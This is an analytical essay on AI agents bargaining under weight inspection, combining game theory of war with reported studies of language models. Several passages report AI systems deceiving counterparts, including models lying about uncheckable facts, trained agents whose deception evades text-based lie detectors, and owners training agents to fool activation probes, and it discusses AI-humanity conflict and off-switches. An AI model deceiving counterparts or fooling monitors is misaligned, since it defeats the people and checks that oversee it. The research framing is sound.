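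The idea of a reservation value also assumes that an agent which accepts 50 would accept 55. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested a similar assumption. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any less attractive one. The table shows how often three OpenAI models passed.

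| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since a drop from 50% to 48% at a single step counts as a failure. The versions also differed in quality, and models may be more consistent about plain sums of money. Still, if an agent's choices reverse like this in a negotiation, it has a range of offers that it sometimes accepts rather than a single walk-away point. Larger models were not always more consistent, but reasoning helped every model, so an inspector should test a copy with the same reasoning setting the counterpart will use.

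### Preferences and willingness to pay

Most of these experiments ask models what they would choose, but the choice has no consequences for them. Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models preferred shorter versions of tedious tasks such as alphabetical sorting, and they avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. An agent that dislikes tedious work might settle early to end a long negotiation, although the study didn't test this.

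But a consistent preference may have little effect on how a model acts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then gave each model writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. Judges compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low, without knowing which was which. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models were able to write better, since work done under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

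This result is a serious problem for inferring resolve from a model's choices. It isn't decisive, because writing a better essay is different from refusing a bad offer. A refusal is a choice between two outcomes, and models' preferences are most consistent in choices of that kind.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the weights hold some stable preferences, mostly broad ones, such as ranking a saved life above a sum of money. The finer trade-offs that determine a walk-away price vary too much from task to task for an inspector to measure them once and rely on the result.

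### Reading the value from activations

An inspector might have the context as well as the weights. It could then run the model on the counterpart's real instructions and messages, and look for the walk-away price in the activations after the model has combined its limit with the rest of its information. No one appears to have published such an experiment, though several experiments have recovered related quantities.

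The closest study on this question is *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), in which Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks. They fitted a utility to each task from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict it from activations. On new tasks, predicted and fitted utilities correlated at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

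The probe's scores also changed with the context. When the prompt told the model that it adored cheese, for instance, the scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95 across such prompts. Under the model's normal persona, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, and under an evil persona the order reversed. The model also uses what the probe found when it chooses, because adding the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracting it for the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change.

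If a sentence about cheese can change such a reading, a sentence about a rival offer of 70 might too. The inspector would then have to turn utilities into a price. Suppose a probe gave accepting 50 a utility of 0.1, accepting 60 a utility of 0.6, and walking away a utility of 0.3. The agent's reservation value would be about 54, the price at which accepting and walking away are equally attractive. It is unknown whether a probe trained on preferences between tasks would give sensible readings for prices. The probe trained on the normal persona also predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of only 0.24, so an inspector would need to train the probe on activations from the role the agent plays in the negotiation.

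Other papers study some of the inputs to a reservation value. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) shows that linear probes can recover the beliefs a model forms about a hidden process as it reads the process's output. A bargaining agent also has to form beliefs about something hidden, but the probes used positions at least 15,000 tokens into the text, and most price negotiations would be far shorter than that. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses probes to find where a model represents its preference between sooner and later rewards, and tests whether changing the activations there changes its choices. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), a probe predicted simulated agents' preferences with 82% accuracy on new trials.

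*Market Signal Injection* (2026) comes closer to commerce. It studies four models that set prices in a simulated two-firm market, and records each model's activations just before it responds. But its probes compare models that have read different market text, and don't estimate the lowest price a model would accept.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give a model thousands of random limits, train a probe to recover them, and then test the probe on negotiations with no stated limit, where the model has to work one out from a rival offer and a deadline. That test matters most, because an inspector who can see a limit in the instructions doesn't need a probe. The researchers would also have to change the recovered value inside the model and check that this changes which offers it accepts. Otherwise the probe might only have found a number that the model had read.

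Even when no limit is written down, an inspector with the weights and the full context can find it more simply by running a copy up to the present moment, offering it 50, and seeing whether it accepts. The inspector then resets the copy and offers 25 or 75, halving the range each time. Seven offers will locate a limit between 0 and 100 to within one unit, if the copy's answers are consistent and it doesn't treat the exercise as a test.

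Both methods need the context, which is not in the weights file. A company that publishes its model's weights can keep the instructions, rival offers and deadlines on its own servers. It can also change the limit after an inspection by editing one line of the prompt. So the reply is right that a reservation value may be recoverable from the weights and context together, but this doesn't help an inspector who has only the weights.

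### An agent with one fixed limit

The weights could contain a reservation value if training taught the agent to hold the same limit in every negotiation. For example, a company that sells one product might train its agent on thousands of negotiations in which the seller never accepts less than 50, and never mention that number in the agent's instructions. If the training works, the weights contain the limit, and an inspector could find it by making offers to a copy of the model without knowing anything about the company's situation.

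Training on varied limits has a different effect. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two small Qwen models on negotiations in which the limits changed from product to product. After training, the models' share of the gains was more even across cheap and expensive goods, including against opponents that were absent from training. The researchers conclude that the models had learned strategies that scale with an item's value rather than memorising prices. This is the expected result if training shaped the function f and the prompt still supplied its inputs.

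A fixed limit is also costly for the company. The agent would still sell for 50 if it had a rival offer of 70, and it would sell nothing if the market price fell to 40. Most owners would presumably prefer an agent that can respond to such changes.

An inspector who finds a limit of 50 in a copy must also check whether it holds across prompts. The copy might refuse 45 when it has no instructions but accept 45 when the prompt says that the owner needs cash by Friday. In that case, 50 is only a default, and the real limit depends on a prompt that the inspector hasn't seen. If the copy kept to 50 under many prompts, including ones that order it to accept less, that would be evidence of a fixed limit, though an untried prompt could still change it.

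## How does bargaining go when strength is visible and resolve is hidden?

An inspector might know p, a counterpart's chance of winning a fight, but have to guess c, the counterpart's cost of fighting relative to the prize. Political scientists have long studied this kind of bargaining and compared it with the opposite case, in which each side knows the other's costs but not its strength.

### Why rational parties fight

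Fearon asked why two sides ever fight when a settlement could leave both better off. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A wins a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 0.1. A's reservation value is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to fighting. Such a bargaining range exists whenever fighting is costly, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs.

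The argument assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side enjoys gambling, and that the parties can divide the prize. Fearon thinks the last assumption is easier to satisfy than it looks, because parties can add a payment or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

If a better deal always exists, something must stop the parties from finding it or keeping it. Fearon offers two main explanations. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to misrepresent them. The other is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to fighting.

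The first explanation requires more than ignorance, because the parties could avoid the losses of a fight by telling each other what they know. Their incentive to misrepresent that information makes the ignorance hard to remove.

### Visible strength, hidden resolve

A's chance of winning is still 0.6 and its cost of fighting is still 0.1, and both sides know these numbers. Only B knows B's cost. A thinks every value between 0 and 0.4 is equally likely. A makes one final offer, and if B refuses, they fight.

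If A offers B a share y, B compares it with 0.4 − c, its expected payoff from fighting, where c is B's cost. B fights if its cost is below 0.4 − y, which has a probability of (0.4 − y)/0.4. A gets 0.5 on average from a fight and 1 − y from an agreement, so its average payoff is

0.5 × (0.4 − y)/0.4 + (1 − y) × y/0.4 = 0.5 + 1.25y − 2.5y².

| Share A offers B | Chance of war | A's average payoff |
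|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.600 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.650 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 0.656 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.650 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0.600 |

A's best offer is 0.25, and war follows 37.5% of the time. Offering 0.4 would have avoided this risk but given 0.15 more than necessary to every B that would have accepted 0.25.

Fearon's appendix gives the general rule. Let H(z) be the probability that B's cost is below z, and h(z) its density. Unless the best choice is at one of the extremes, A should demand p + z for itself, where z solves

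h(z)/(1 − H(z)) = 1/(z + A's cost).

In the example, the rule becomes 1/(0.4 − z) = 1/(z + 0.1), so z is 0.15 and A demands 0.75. If A's cost of fighting were zero, war would follow half the time. A would stop risking war only if that cost reached 0.4.

The two sides agree completely about who is stronger, but they fight in more than a third of cases. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that war is very unlikely between nations that agree on their relative strength. Fearon uses a model of this kind to reject that claim.

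A 60/40 split would avoid all of these wars. Every possible B would accept it, because no B expects more than 0.4 from a fight, and A would get more than the 0.5 it expects from fighting. War happens because A prefers to gamble and the procedure lets A make the final offer. If B made the final offer instead, it would know that A accepts anything above 0.5, so it would offer just over that amount whatever its own cost was, and there would be no war.

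### Why B can't just say how resolute it is

Fearon proves that if B can announce its cost before A makes the offer, A makes the same offer whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing, as long as A doesn't choose its offer at random. If some announcement led A to offer more, every B would make it, including those that would have settled for very little, so A would learn nothing from it.

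In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A signal can show resolve if it carries a burden or risk that a less resolute party would not want to accept. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who backed down. Many of these signals are informative because they make war more likely, so using them to reduce uncertainty about resolve can cause the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

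### Procedures that always keep the peace

Fey and Ramsay looked for results that hold for every possible bargaining procedure, from a single final offer to any number of offers, threats or mediators.

When both sides know the chance of winning and only the costs of war are private, Fey and Ramsay found that some procedures avoid war entirely. In the simplest, an arbitrator proposes giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Neither side has a reason to refuse, because fighting can't be worth more to it than that share. Direct bargaining can also work. They point to a model by Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) in which the sides take turns making offers and either may go to war at any time, and which has an equilibrium that is always peaceful.

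In any bargaining procedure that never leads to war, a party can't expect a larger share for being resolute. Its expected share must be the same whether its cost of fighting is high or low, because otherwise a high-cost party would imitate a low-cost one. If both sides' costs are private and could be as low as zero, that share must be exactly p for one side and 1 − p for the other.

A party can therefore profit from its resolve only under a procedure that carries some risk of war. When A makes the final offer, a B with no cost of fighting refuses, fights and gets 0.4 on average, while a less resolute B, with a cost of 0.3, accepts 0.25. Under the arbitrator, both get 0.4.

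### Visible resolve, hidden strength

Now suppose both sides know that a fight would take c from each of them, but only B knows its own strength. B wins with probability 0.2 or 0.7, and A thinks the two are equally likely.

A settlement that always keeps the peace has to satisfy the strong B, so it must give B at least 0.7 − c. The weak B must get the same, or it would claim to be strong. That leaves A with at most 0.3 + c. A's own chance of winning is 0.8 against the weak B and 0.3 against the strong one, or 0.55 on average, so A expects 0.55 − c from a fight. It accepts the settlement only if

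0.3 + c ≥ 0.55 − c, which means c ≥ 0.125.

The strong B's chance of winning and A's average chance add up to 1.25. The prize is worth only 1, so fighting must cost the two sides at least 0.25 in total for both to accept a peaceful split. When resolve was hidden, the chances were 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to exactly 1, so even a small cost of fighting leaves room for a deal everyone will accept.

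Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that when strength is private and the total cost of fighting is below a threshold, every procedure that lets the parties reject a settlement carries some risk of war. The threshold is one side's average chance of winning when it is as strong as it could be, plus the same figure for the other side, minus 1. If the total cost is at or above the threshold, at least one such procedure always avoids war.

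Economists call hidden resolve a case of private values, because B's secret affects only what B gets from a fight. A's payoff from fighting is 0.5 whether B's cost is 0 or 0.4. Hidden strength is a case of interdependent values, because B's secret also determines what A would get. A therefore has to treat B's behaviour in the talks as evidence about A's own payoff from fighting.

A procedure can get B to reveal its strength only by making a claim of strength dangerous. Let c be 0.05, so the strong B needs 0.65. If B admits to being weak, A expects 0.75 from a fight and won't give B more than 0.25. A weak B that claims to be strong and gets away with it receives 0.65, while one that ends up fighting gets 0.15. To make honesty at least as attractive, the talks would have to break down four times out of five whenever B claims to be strong:

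0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.25.

An outsider could prevent these wars by adding to the prize. At c = 0.05, the strong B wants 0.65 and A wants 0.5, so a subsidy of 0.15 would be enough. Fey and Ramsay suggest that a powerful state or an international organisation might pay it, but they note that the amount needed can approach the value of the whole prize.

Their example of hidden strength is the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours. After the 1967 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they were unsure how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own largely untested army. It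 could not have corrected Russia's mistake without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

These cases don't show which kind of uncertainty causes more wars. Fearon wrote in 1995 that leaders in a crisis very often revised their view of an opponent's resolve, but that he knew of no clear case in which they took its firmness as evidence that it was stronger than they had thought. He therefore suggested that private information about strength may matter less than the theory implies, and that leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated situation may matter more.

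### Strength that is hard to measure

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a conflict between AI systems and humanity would involve unusually deep uncertainty about strength. Benchmarks measure the share of questions a model answers correctly, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a chance of victory. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and the fighting might take unfamiliar forms, such as a struggle for control of parts of the internet. Goldstein adds that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when uncertainty is already so high.

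Uncertainty that both sides share is less of a problem than uncertainty that leads them to different estimates. If neither side can tell who would win, both may put the chance at one half and settle on an even split. Goldstein recognises this but gives two reasons to expect different estimates: humans may be overconfident, and humans and AI systems may draw different conclusions from the same data. In Fearon's terms, the second reason is a failure of perfect rationality, because fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate.

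Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities, and the example above shows why even an imperfect measurement could help. If a test that both sides trusted narrowed B's chance of winning to either 0.4 or 0.5, again with equal probability, the total cost needed for a peaceful procedure would fall from 0.25 to 0.05.

### How one proof covers every procedure

Nobody could check every possible way of negotiating one by one, so Fey and Ramsay use a result from economics called the revelation principle. If each side told its secret to an adviser who then bargained exactly as that side would have, the outcome would be the same. Neither side would gain by lying to its adviser, because the adviser would then follow a strategy that the side could have used itself and had no reason to choose. Every bargaining procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both sides report their secrets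 truthfully, so if no procedure of this truthful kind can always keep the peace, no procedure can.

In one of their examples, country 1 challenges country 2, which can resist or give in. If country 2 resists, country 1 can fight or back down. Each country has either a low or a high cost of fighting. In the equilibrium they study, country 2 resists only if its cost is low, and country 1 then fights only if its own cost is low. In the equivalent scheme, each country reports its cost, and the matching outcome follows, which is war if both report a low cost. A high-cost country 1 has no reason to report a low cost, because it could end up in a war it would rather avoid.

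The most important assumption is that agreements are voluntary. Each side can reject a settlement after seeing the terms and considering what they reveal about the other side. This assumption fits states well, because no court can force them to comply. It fits companies less well, because two companies can sign a binding arbitration agreement before they know how strong their cases will be.

Fey and Ramsay also assume that a settlement wastes nothing, that the two sides' secrets are statistically independent, and that both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each secret is. They say that their main results hold even if there is some fighting before a settlement. But each of their cases has only one kind of secret, and they leave the case where a party hides both its strength and its costs for later work. Real disputes probably often involve both, so a bargainer who knows a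 counterpart's strength only approximately would be somewhere between the two cases.

### The dispute over mutual optimism

In 2007, Fey and Ramsay argued that a popular explanation of war, that both sides fight because both expect to win, can't hold between rational parties. If A sees that B is willing to fight, A should conclude that B has favorable information about its own chances, and B should conclude the same about A. Before both are willing to fight, at least one of them should become pessimistic enough to prefer talks.

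Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the model behind this argument lets either side impose peace on the other. War happens only if both sides stand firm, and if either chooses to negotiate, both receive terms fixed in advance. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning and a cost of 1/4, so fighting is worth 1/4 to each. The fixed terms give one side 4/5 and the other 1/5. The second side would rather fight, but the first can choose to negotiate and leave it with 1/5. The model has no war even though both sides know everything, so we can't learn much about optimism from the absence of war.

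In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, the final-offer game with hidden strength, war happens when B is strong and A is confident enough of B's weakness to make a low offer. They call both sides optimistic in this situation, and conclude that war occurs if and only if optimism is mutual.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated part of this reply. They argued that once a strong B refuses, A knows that B is strong and would like to make a better offer, but the rules of the game don't allow it, so the war comes from the rules and not from optimism. Slantchev and Tarar answer that A may still be optimistic after a refusal. Suppose B's chance of winning is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, all equally likely, and each side's cost of war is 0.1. A's best first offer is 0.15, which only the weakest B accepts. If B refuses and A can make one last offer, A does better on average by offering 0.4 than by offering the 0.65 that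 would guarantee peace.

They also examine what happens if A can always reopen the talks and so prevent B from fighting. If A is satisfied with the existing division, it never has to offer B anything, and B has to keep a share it values less than a war.

This settles the dispute in favour of Slantchev and Tarar wherever either side can start a fight alone, as a company can by filing a lawsuit. In their 2011 article, Fey and Ramsay also assume that either side can start a war alone, and they describe the two sets of results as complementary. But Slantchev and Tarar's result depends on a broad definition of optimism. In the earlier example with costs of 0.05, A would count as optimistic even if it thought there was an 80% chance that B was strong, because a low offer would still give A more on average. The model explains why A gambles, but calling the reason "optimism" is misleading.

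### When nobody can enforce the deal

Parties that know everything about each other may still fight if they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Fearon's main example is a change in strength over time. Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, and each year of delay reduces that value by a tenth, so the whole stream is worth 10 today. B would win a war with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.2 from next year on. A war reduces B's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps the prize for good.

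Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to B. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. From next year on, A can push B down to the value of a war B would probably lose, 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9 to B, so B attacks.

A permanent split that gave B 0.65 a year would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A. If a war also takes 1 from A's payoff, fighting now gives A only 2, so both would prefer the split. But once A is stronger, it has no reason to keep giving B that share. B fears only the terms it will then have to accept in peace, not a later attack by A.

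A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. If A wins with probability 0.7 when it attacks first and 0.4 when B does, and each side loses 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting, then A will attack unless it gets at least 0.6, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.5. Every split gives at least one of them a reason to attack, even though both would prefer many of those splits to a war.

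Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power explain both of these cases, as well as disputes over assets that would make the winner stronger. He also thinks that hidden information explains some wars badly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew a lot about each other's strength and resolve. As Britain learned more about Hitler in the 1930s, it became more certain that it faced an opponent it was not willing to satisfy. Britain's initial uncertainty looks like a case of hidden resolve, but in Fearon's model of hidden resolve, better information would have led to a deal.

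Goldstein expects AI to produce power shifts of this kind, because AI capabilities grow with computing power and data, sometimes jump suddenly, and may eventually include self-improvement. Some agreements would also shift power. Allowing AI systems limited self-improvement would strengthen them in the next negotiation, while giving humans a reliable off-switch would weaken the AI systems. Measuring an opponent's present strength accurately doesn't solve this problem, and may even give the slower-growing side a reason to attack if it shows that the opponent is growing quickly.

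### Who chooses the procedure?

A peaceful procedure helps only if the parties use it. In the hidden-resolve example, A expects 0.656 from making a final offer and only 0.6 from the arbitrator, while B expects about 0.278 from A's offer and 0.4 from the arbitrator. Arbitration would save the 0.066 that war destroys on average, but A would refuse it if it could insist on making a final offer.

B gains more from arbitration than A loses, so it might try to pay A to agree, but the offer would reveal that B could accept less than 0.4. A B with no cost of fighting gets 0.4 either way and would pay nothing, so only a less resolute B would make the offer. Fey and Ramsay leave open how parties choose a procedure and suggest treating that choice as part of a larger game.

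The same problem arises when strength is hidden. At c = 0.15, a settlement that gives B 0.55 would always keep the peace and leave A with 0.45. If A can make a final offer, it does better by offering 0.05. The weak B accepts, leaving A with 0.95, while the strong B fights, leaving A with 0.15 on average. This offer gives A an overall average of 0.55, but it leads to war half the time.

A party may take such a gamble even when neither side has a secret. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of a country's resources before either side knows how strong the rebels will be. When the possible range of rebel strength is narrow, the government offers enough to guarantee peace. When the range is wider, an offer that guarantees peace may still exist, but the government prefers to offer less and risk a war.

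## What can AI agents still bluff about when their weights are inspected?

An inspector who knows a party's strength can cap its demands. The party in the earlier example, with a 0.6 chance of winning and a reservation value of 0.5, could demand 0.7 by exaggerating its strength. Once its counterpart knows the true chance, no claim about resolve can justify a demand above 0.6. The party can still pretend that a fight would do it no harm, but it gains at most 0.1 from this.

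A less resolute party has more room to bluff. A party with the same strength but a cost of 0.4 has a true reservation value of 0.2, and it can still claim anything up to 0.6. Measuring strength is therefore least effective at restraining the parties that would gain most from bluffing about resolve.

Inspection also works better against exaggeration than against concealment. Hiding strength helps a party that plans a surprise attack, as Japan did in 1904.

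### Where the bluff moves

If an agent can't exaggerate what its model can do, it can still mislead a counterpart about everything that the weights file doesn't contain.

| The agent's claim | Where the evidence is | How the agent could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "We would win in court" | The weights, plus the owner's money and tools | Exaggerate the budget behind the model |
| "A lawsuit would cost us very little" | The owner's finances and goals | Overstate how much the owner values the prize |
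| "Another buyer has offered 70" | Documents outside the model | Invent the offer, or leave out its conditions |
| "My owner forbids me to sell below 75" | The agent's instructions | Invent the rule, or show a prompt that the owner will soon replace |

Experiments with language models suggest that deception adapts in this way. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) uses a game in which a sender, such as someone selling a used car, knows several facts that a receiver has to estimate. The receiver can check some of them within a limited budget, and the sender is penalized if a fully reliable check contradicts a claim. The researchers distinguished false claims about checkable facts, false claims about uncheckable ones, and omissions. In tournaments among five models, senders changed their mix of these tactics depending on what the receiver could verify. Models that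 did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, so an agent that bluffs well may still be easy to fool.

The last row of the table is a special case, because the owner can make the claim true. If the owner writes a minimum of 75 into the prompt, the agent will probably refuse 70 even when 70 would be a good deal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party gains credibility by limiting its own future options. A strict instruction limits the owner's options, but only slightly if the owner can change the prompt an hour later.

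### Signals and indices

Like AI agents, governments have to judge one another's resolve. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence they use into signals and indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has its meaning by convention, and a dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one can. An index is evidence that observers believe is directly connected to the capability or intention itself, which makes it hard to fake.

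A passed test is an index of a model's ability, but the statement "We will never accept less than half" is only a signal of its resolve. An inspector would like an index of resolve too, and might hope to find one in some pattern of the model's activations.

Observers who lack good evidence of an adversary's intentions tend to infer them from whatever evidence they have. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, often from meetings with the other side's leaders, while intelligence organisations relied on military capabilities, which they already had the staff and methods to count. An AI inspector could easily do as the intelligence organisations did. It would have detailed measurements of a counterpart's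 strength and might infer determination from them, even though a strong party can still lose a lot by fighting.

### How language models bluff

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each model announced an action and then privately chose one, which could be different. The two matched about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini.

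When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Once a crisis became nuclear, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. This is the reverse of a bluff, since it made opponents underestimate Claude's resolve. In one game, GPT-5.2 bluffed and then did the reverse. It spent 18 turns building a reputation for restraint, and on the last of them it announced a serious escalation but did very little. On the next turn it launched a large nuclear campaign, and a random accident built into the simulation turned this into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of empty threats.

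GPT-5.2's record of backing down was therefore a poor guide to what it would do when it was about to lose. An inspector who tests a private copy in mild disputes could be misled in the same way. Bluffing was also dangerous, because threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. These were war games with no real stakes, and the models may have been playing the kind of leader the scenario seemed to call for.

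In *When Agents Lie* (2026), three leading models played six standard games. In each round, a model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When a model broke its word, it had usually written in its private plan that it would. In the conditions with the most deception, this was true in more than 90% of cases. Deception rates varied between games, from 0% to 98.6% for the same model. Reading the private plans would have exposed most of the deception, but a model writes its plan during the game, so the plan isn't in the weights file.

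Lying about price limits didn't help the models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied. When both sides knew both limits, all five models settled close to an even split. When only one side knew both, that side got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, although game theory predicts it should get most of them. The informed agents made misleading claims that didn't move the price much, then made concessions towards the ambitious offers of their less-informed opponents. In one case where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller played by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum about $1 above its real one.

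Training can make a counterpart that learns an agent's limit more harmful than this result suggests. A small Qwen model rewarded only for its own profit pushed prices down by about 45% of the available gains when it played an informed buyer. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 points on the scale from 0 to 4, and a trained seller's fell by up to 0.72. One trained seller got an average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average. When a single model was trained to play both roles against itself, its offers went past the other side's limit but its messages stayed as bland as before, so a detector that looked only for lies in the text would have missed the change.

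### What an imperfect reading is worth

Suppose an inspector finds a pattern that indicates resolve, but not reliably. For illustration, assume the inspector thinks before the test that there is a 30% chance its counterpart is resolute, and that the test is right 72% of the time whether or not the counterpart is resolute. The 72% comes from Astra's success in picking out malicious adapters (23 of 32 cases), which was not a test of resolve.

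Out of 1,000 such counterparts, 300 are resolute, and the test correctly labels 216 of them. It also gives a "resolute" reading to 28% of the other 700, or 196. So a "resolute" reading raises the probability to

216 / (216 + 196) = 52%.

The opposite reading comes from 84 resolute counterparts and 504 others, and lowers the probability to 84/588, or 14%.

Whether this helps depends on the offers the inspector is considering. Suppose the inspector's side has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight and would suffer losses of 0.3 from it, so fighting is worth 0.3 to that side. A resolute counterpart would suffer no losses from fighting and needs an offer of at least 0.4. The other kind would suffer losses of 0.2 and settle for 0.2. Both kinds would accept an offer of 0.4, which leaves the inspector's side with 0.6. An offer of 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if the counterpart accepts, but a resolute counterpart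 would fight. The low offer is better on average if the probability that the counterpart is resolute is below 40%.

| | No test | 72% test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer after a "resolute" reading | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Offer after the opposite reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inspector's average payoff | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Chance of war | 30% | 8% | 0% |

The test adds less than 0.03 to the inspector's payoff but prevents nearly three-quarters of the wars. If fighting reduced the inspector's payoff by 0.1 instead of 0.3, the low offer would be better at any probability below two-thirds. Neither reading would then change the offer, so the test would add nothing to the inspector's payoff.

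A counterpart that knows about the test has a reason to cheat, since a false "resolute" reading raises its share from 0.2 to 0.4. Suppose owners learn to train their less resolute agents so that 60% of them get this reading. A "resolute" reading then implies only a 34% chance of real resolve, so the inspector goes back to offering everyone 0.2. The cheats gain nothing, and resolute parties have to fight again because the inspector no longer trusts the reading. A pattern in the activations is therefore an index of a trait only while it is hard to train into models that lack the trait.

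### When silence reveals weakness

So far the inspector has had to extract the information. Sometimes a party can choose to prove a fact, and when it can, its silence can also be informative.

Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100, and the two sides always agree on a price halfway between 100 and the buyer's estimate of the seller's best alternative offer. That offer is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60 or 80, and the seller can prove the amount by showing a signed letter. If a seller shows nothing, the buyer might assume the average, 50, and pay 75.

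Sellers with offers of 60 or 80 do better by showing their letters, which gets them 80 or 90. The buyer then concludes that a silent seller has an offer of 20 or 40, assumes 30, and pays 65. Now the seller with an offer of 40 also prefers to show its letter and get 70. Only the seller with an offer of 20 stays silent, so the buyer can infer its offer. Economists call this unravelling.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) lists several conditions under which agents may keep private information hidden. One is that proof is costly. If showing the letter costs 6, a seller with an offer of 40 would end up with 64 by showing it, so it stays silent and takes 65. Another is that the buyer is unsure whether the seller can prove anything. If half of all sellers have signed confidentiality agreements, a silent seller might well have an offer of 80,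 so silent sellers get about 72 instead of 60.

How the parties set the price also matters. If the buyer makes a single final offer, it will pay just over 80 to a seller who proves that its alternative is worth 80, which leaves the seller barely better off than walking away. Sellers then have little reason to prove anything, and unravelling may never start.

Silence from an AI agent would often be ambiguous. Its owner can show a rival's letter, but has no established way to prove how much it would mind a lawsuit. The owner may also have good reasons to keep the weights secret, whatever they would show about its position. Mahmud and colleagues similarly argue that silence loses much of its meaning when checking is expensive or the evidence isn't always available. In one of their examples, an agent reviewing an insurance claim notices that the sender left out the patient's risk factors, draws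 the wrong conclusion, and assesses the claim too favourably.

### Showing strength without showing a weak point

Proof can also reveal more than a party wants to show. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example, adapted from a war model by Slantchev and Tarar, in which a country can prove that its army is strong only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover where the army is vulnerable.

In the earlier case of hidden strength, B wins with probability 0.2 or 0.7, fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, and A makes a final offer. A offers 0.15, which only a weak B accepts. A strong B fights and gets 0.65 on average. Now suppose B has a weak point in one of two places. A would gain 0.1 by attacking the right place and lose 0.2 by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. A successful attack would reduce B's payoff by 0.1.

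If a strong B lets inspectors in, A will raise its offer to 0.65 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 0.55. B prefers to keep its secret and fight, although both sides would rather have a settlement without the attack.

Sharing model weights raises the same difficulty, since a counterpart that receives them to confirm an agent's strength can also use them to prepare for the negotiation. It can rehearse thousands of times against a private copy and look for the opening offer or phrase that makes the agent give in. Some models already agree to sell at a loss against a strong bargainer, and a counterpart with a copy could search for the conditions that make such mistakes more common.

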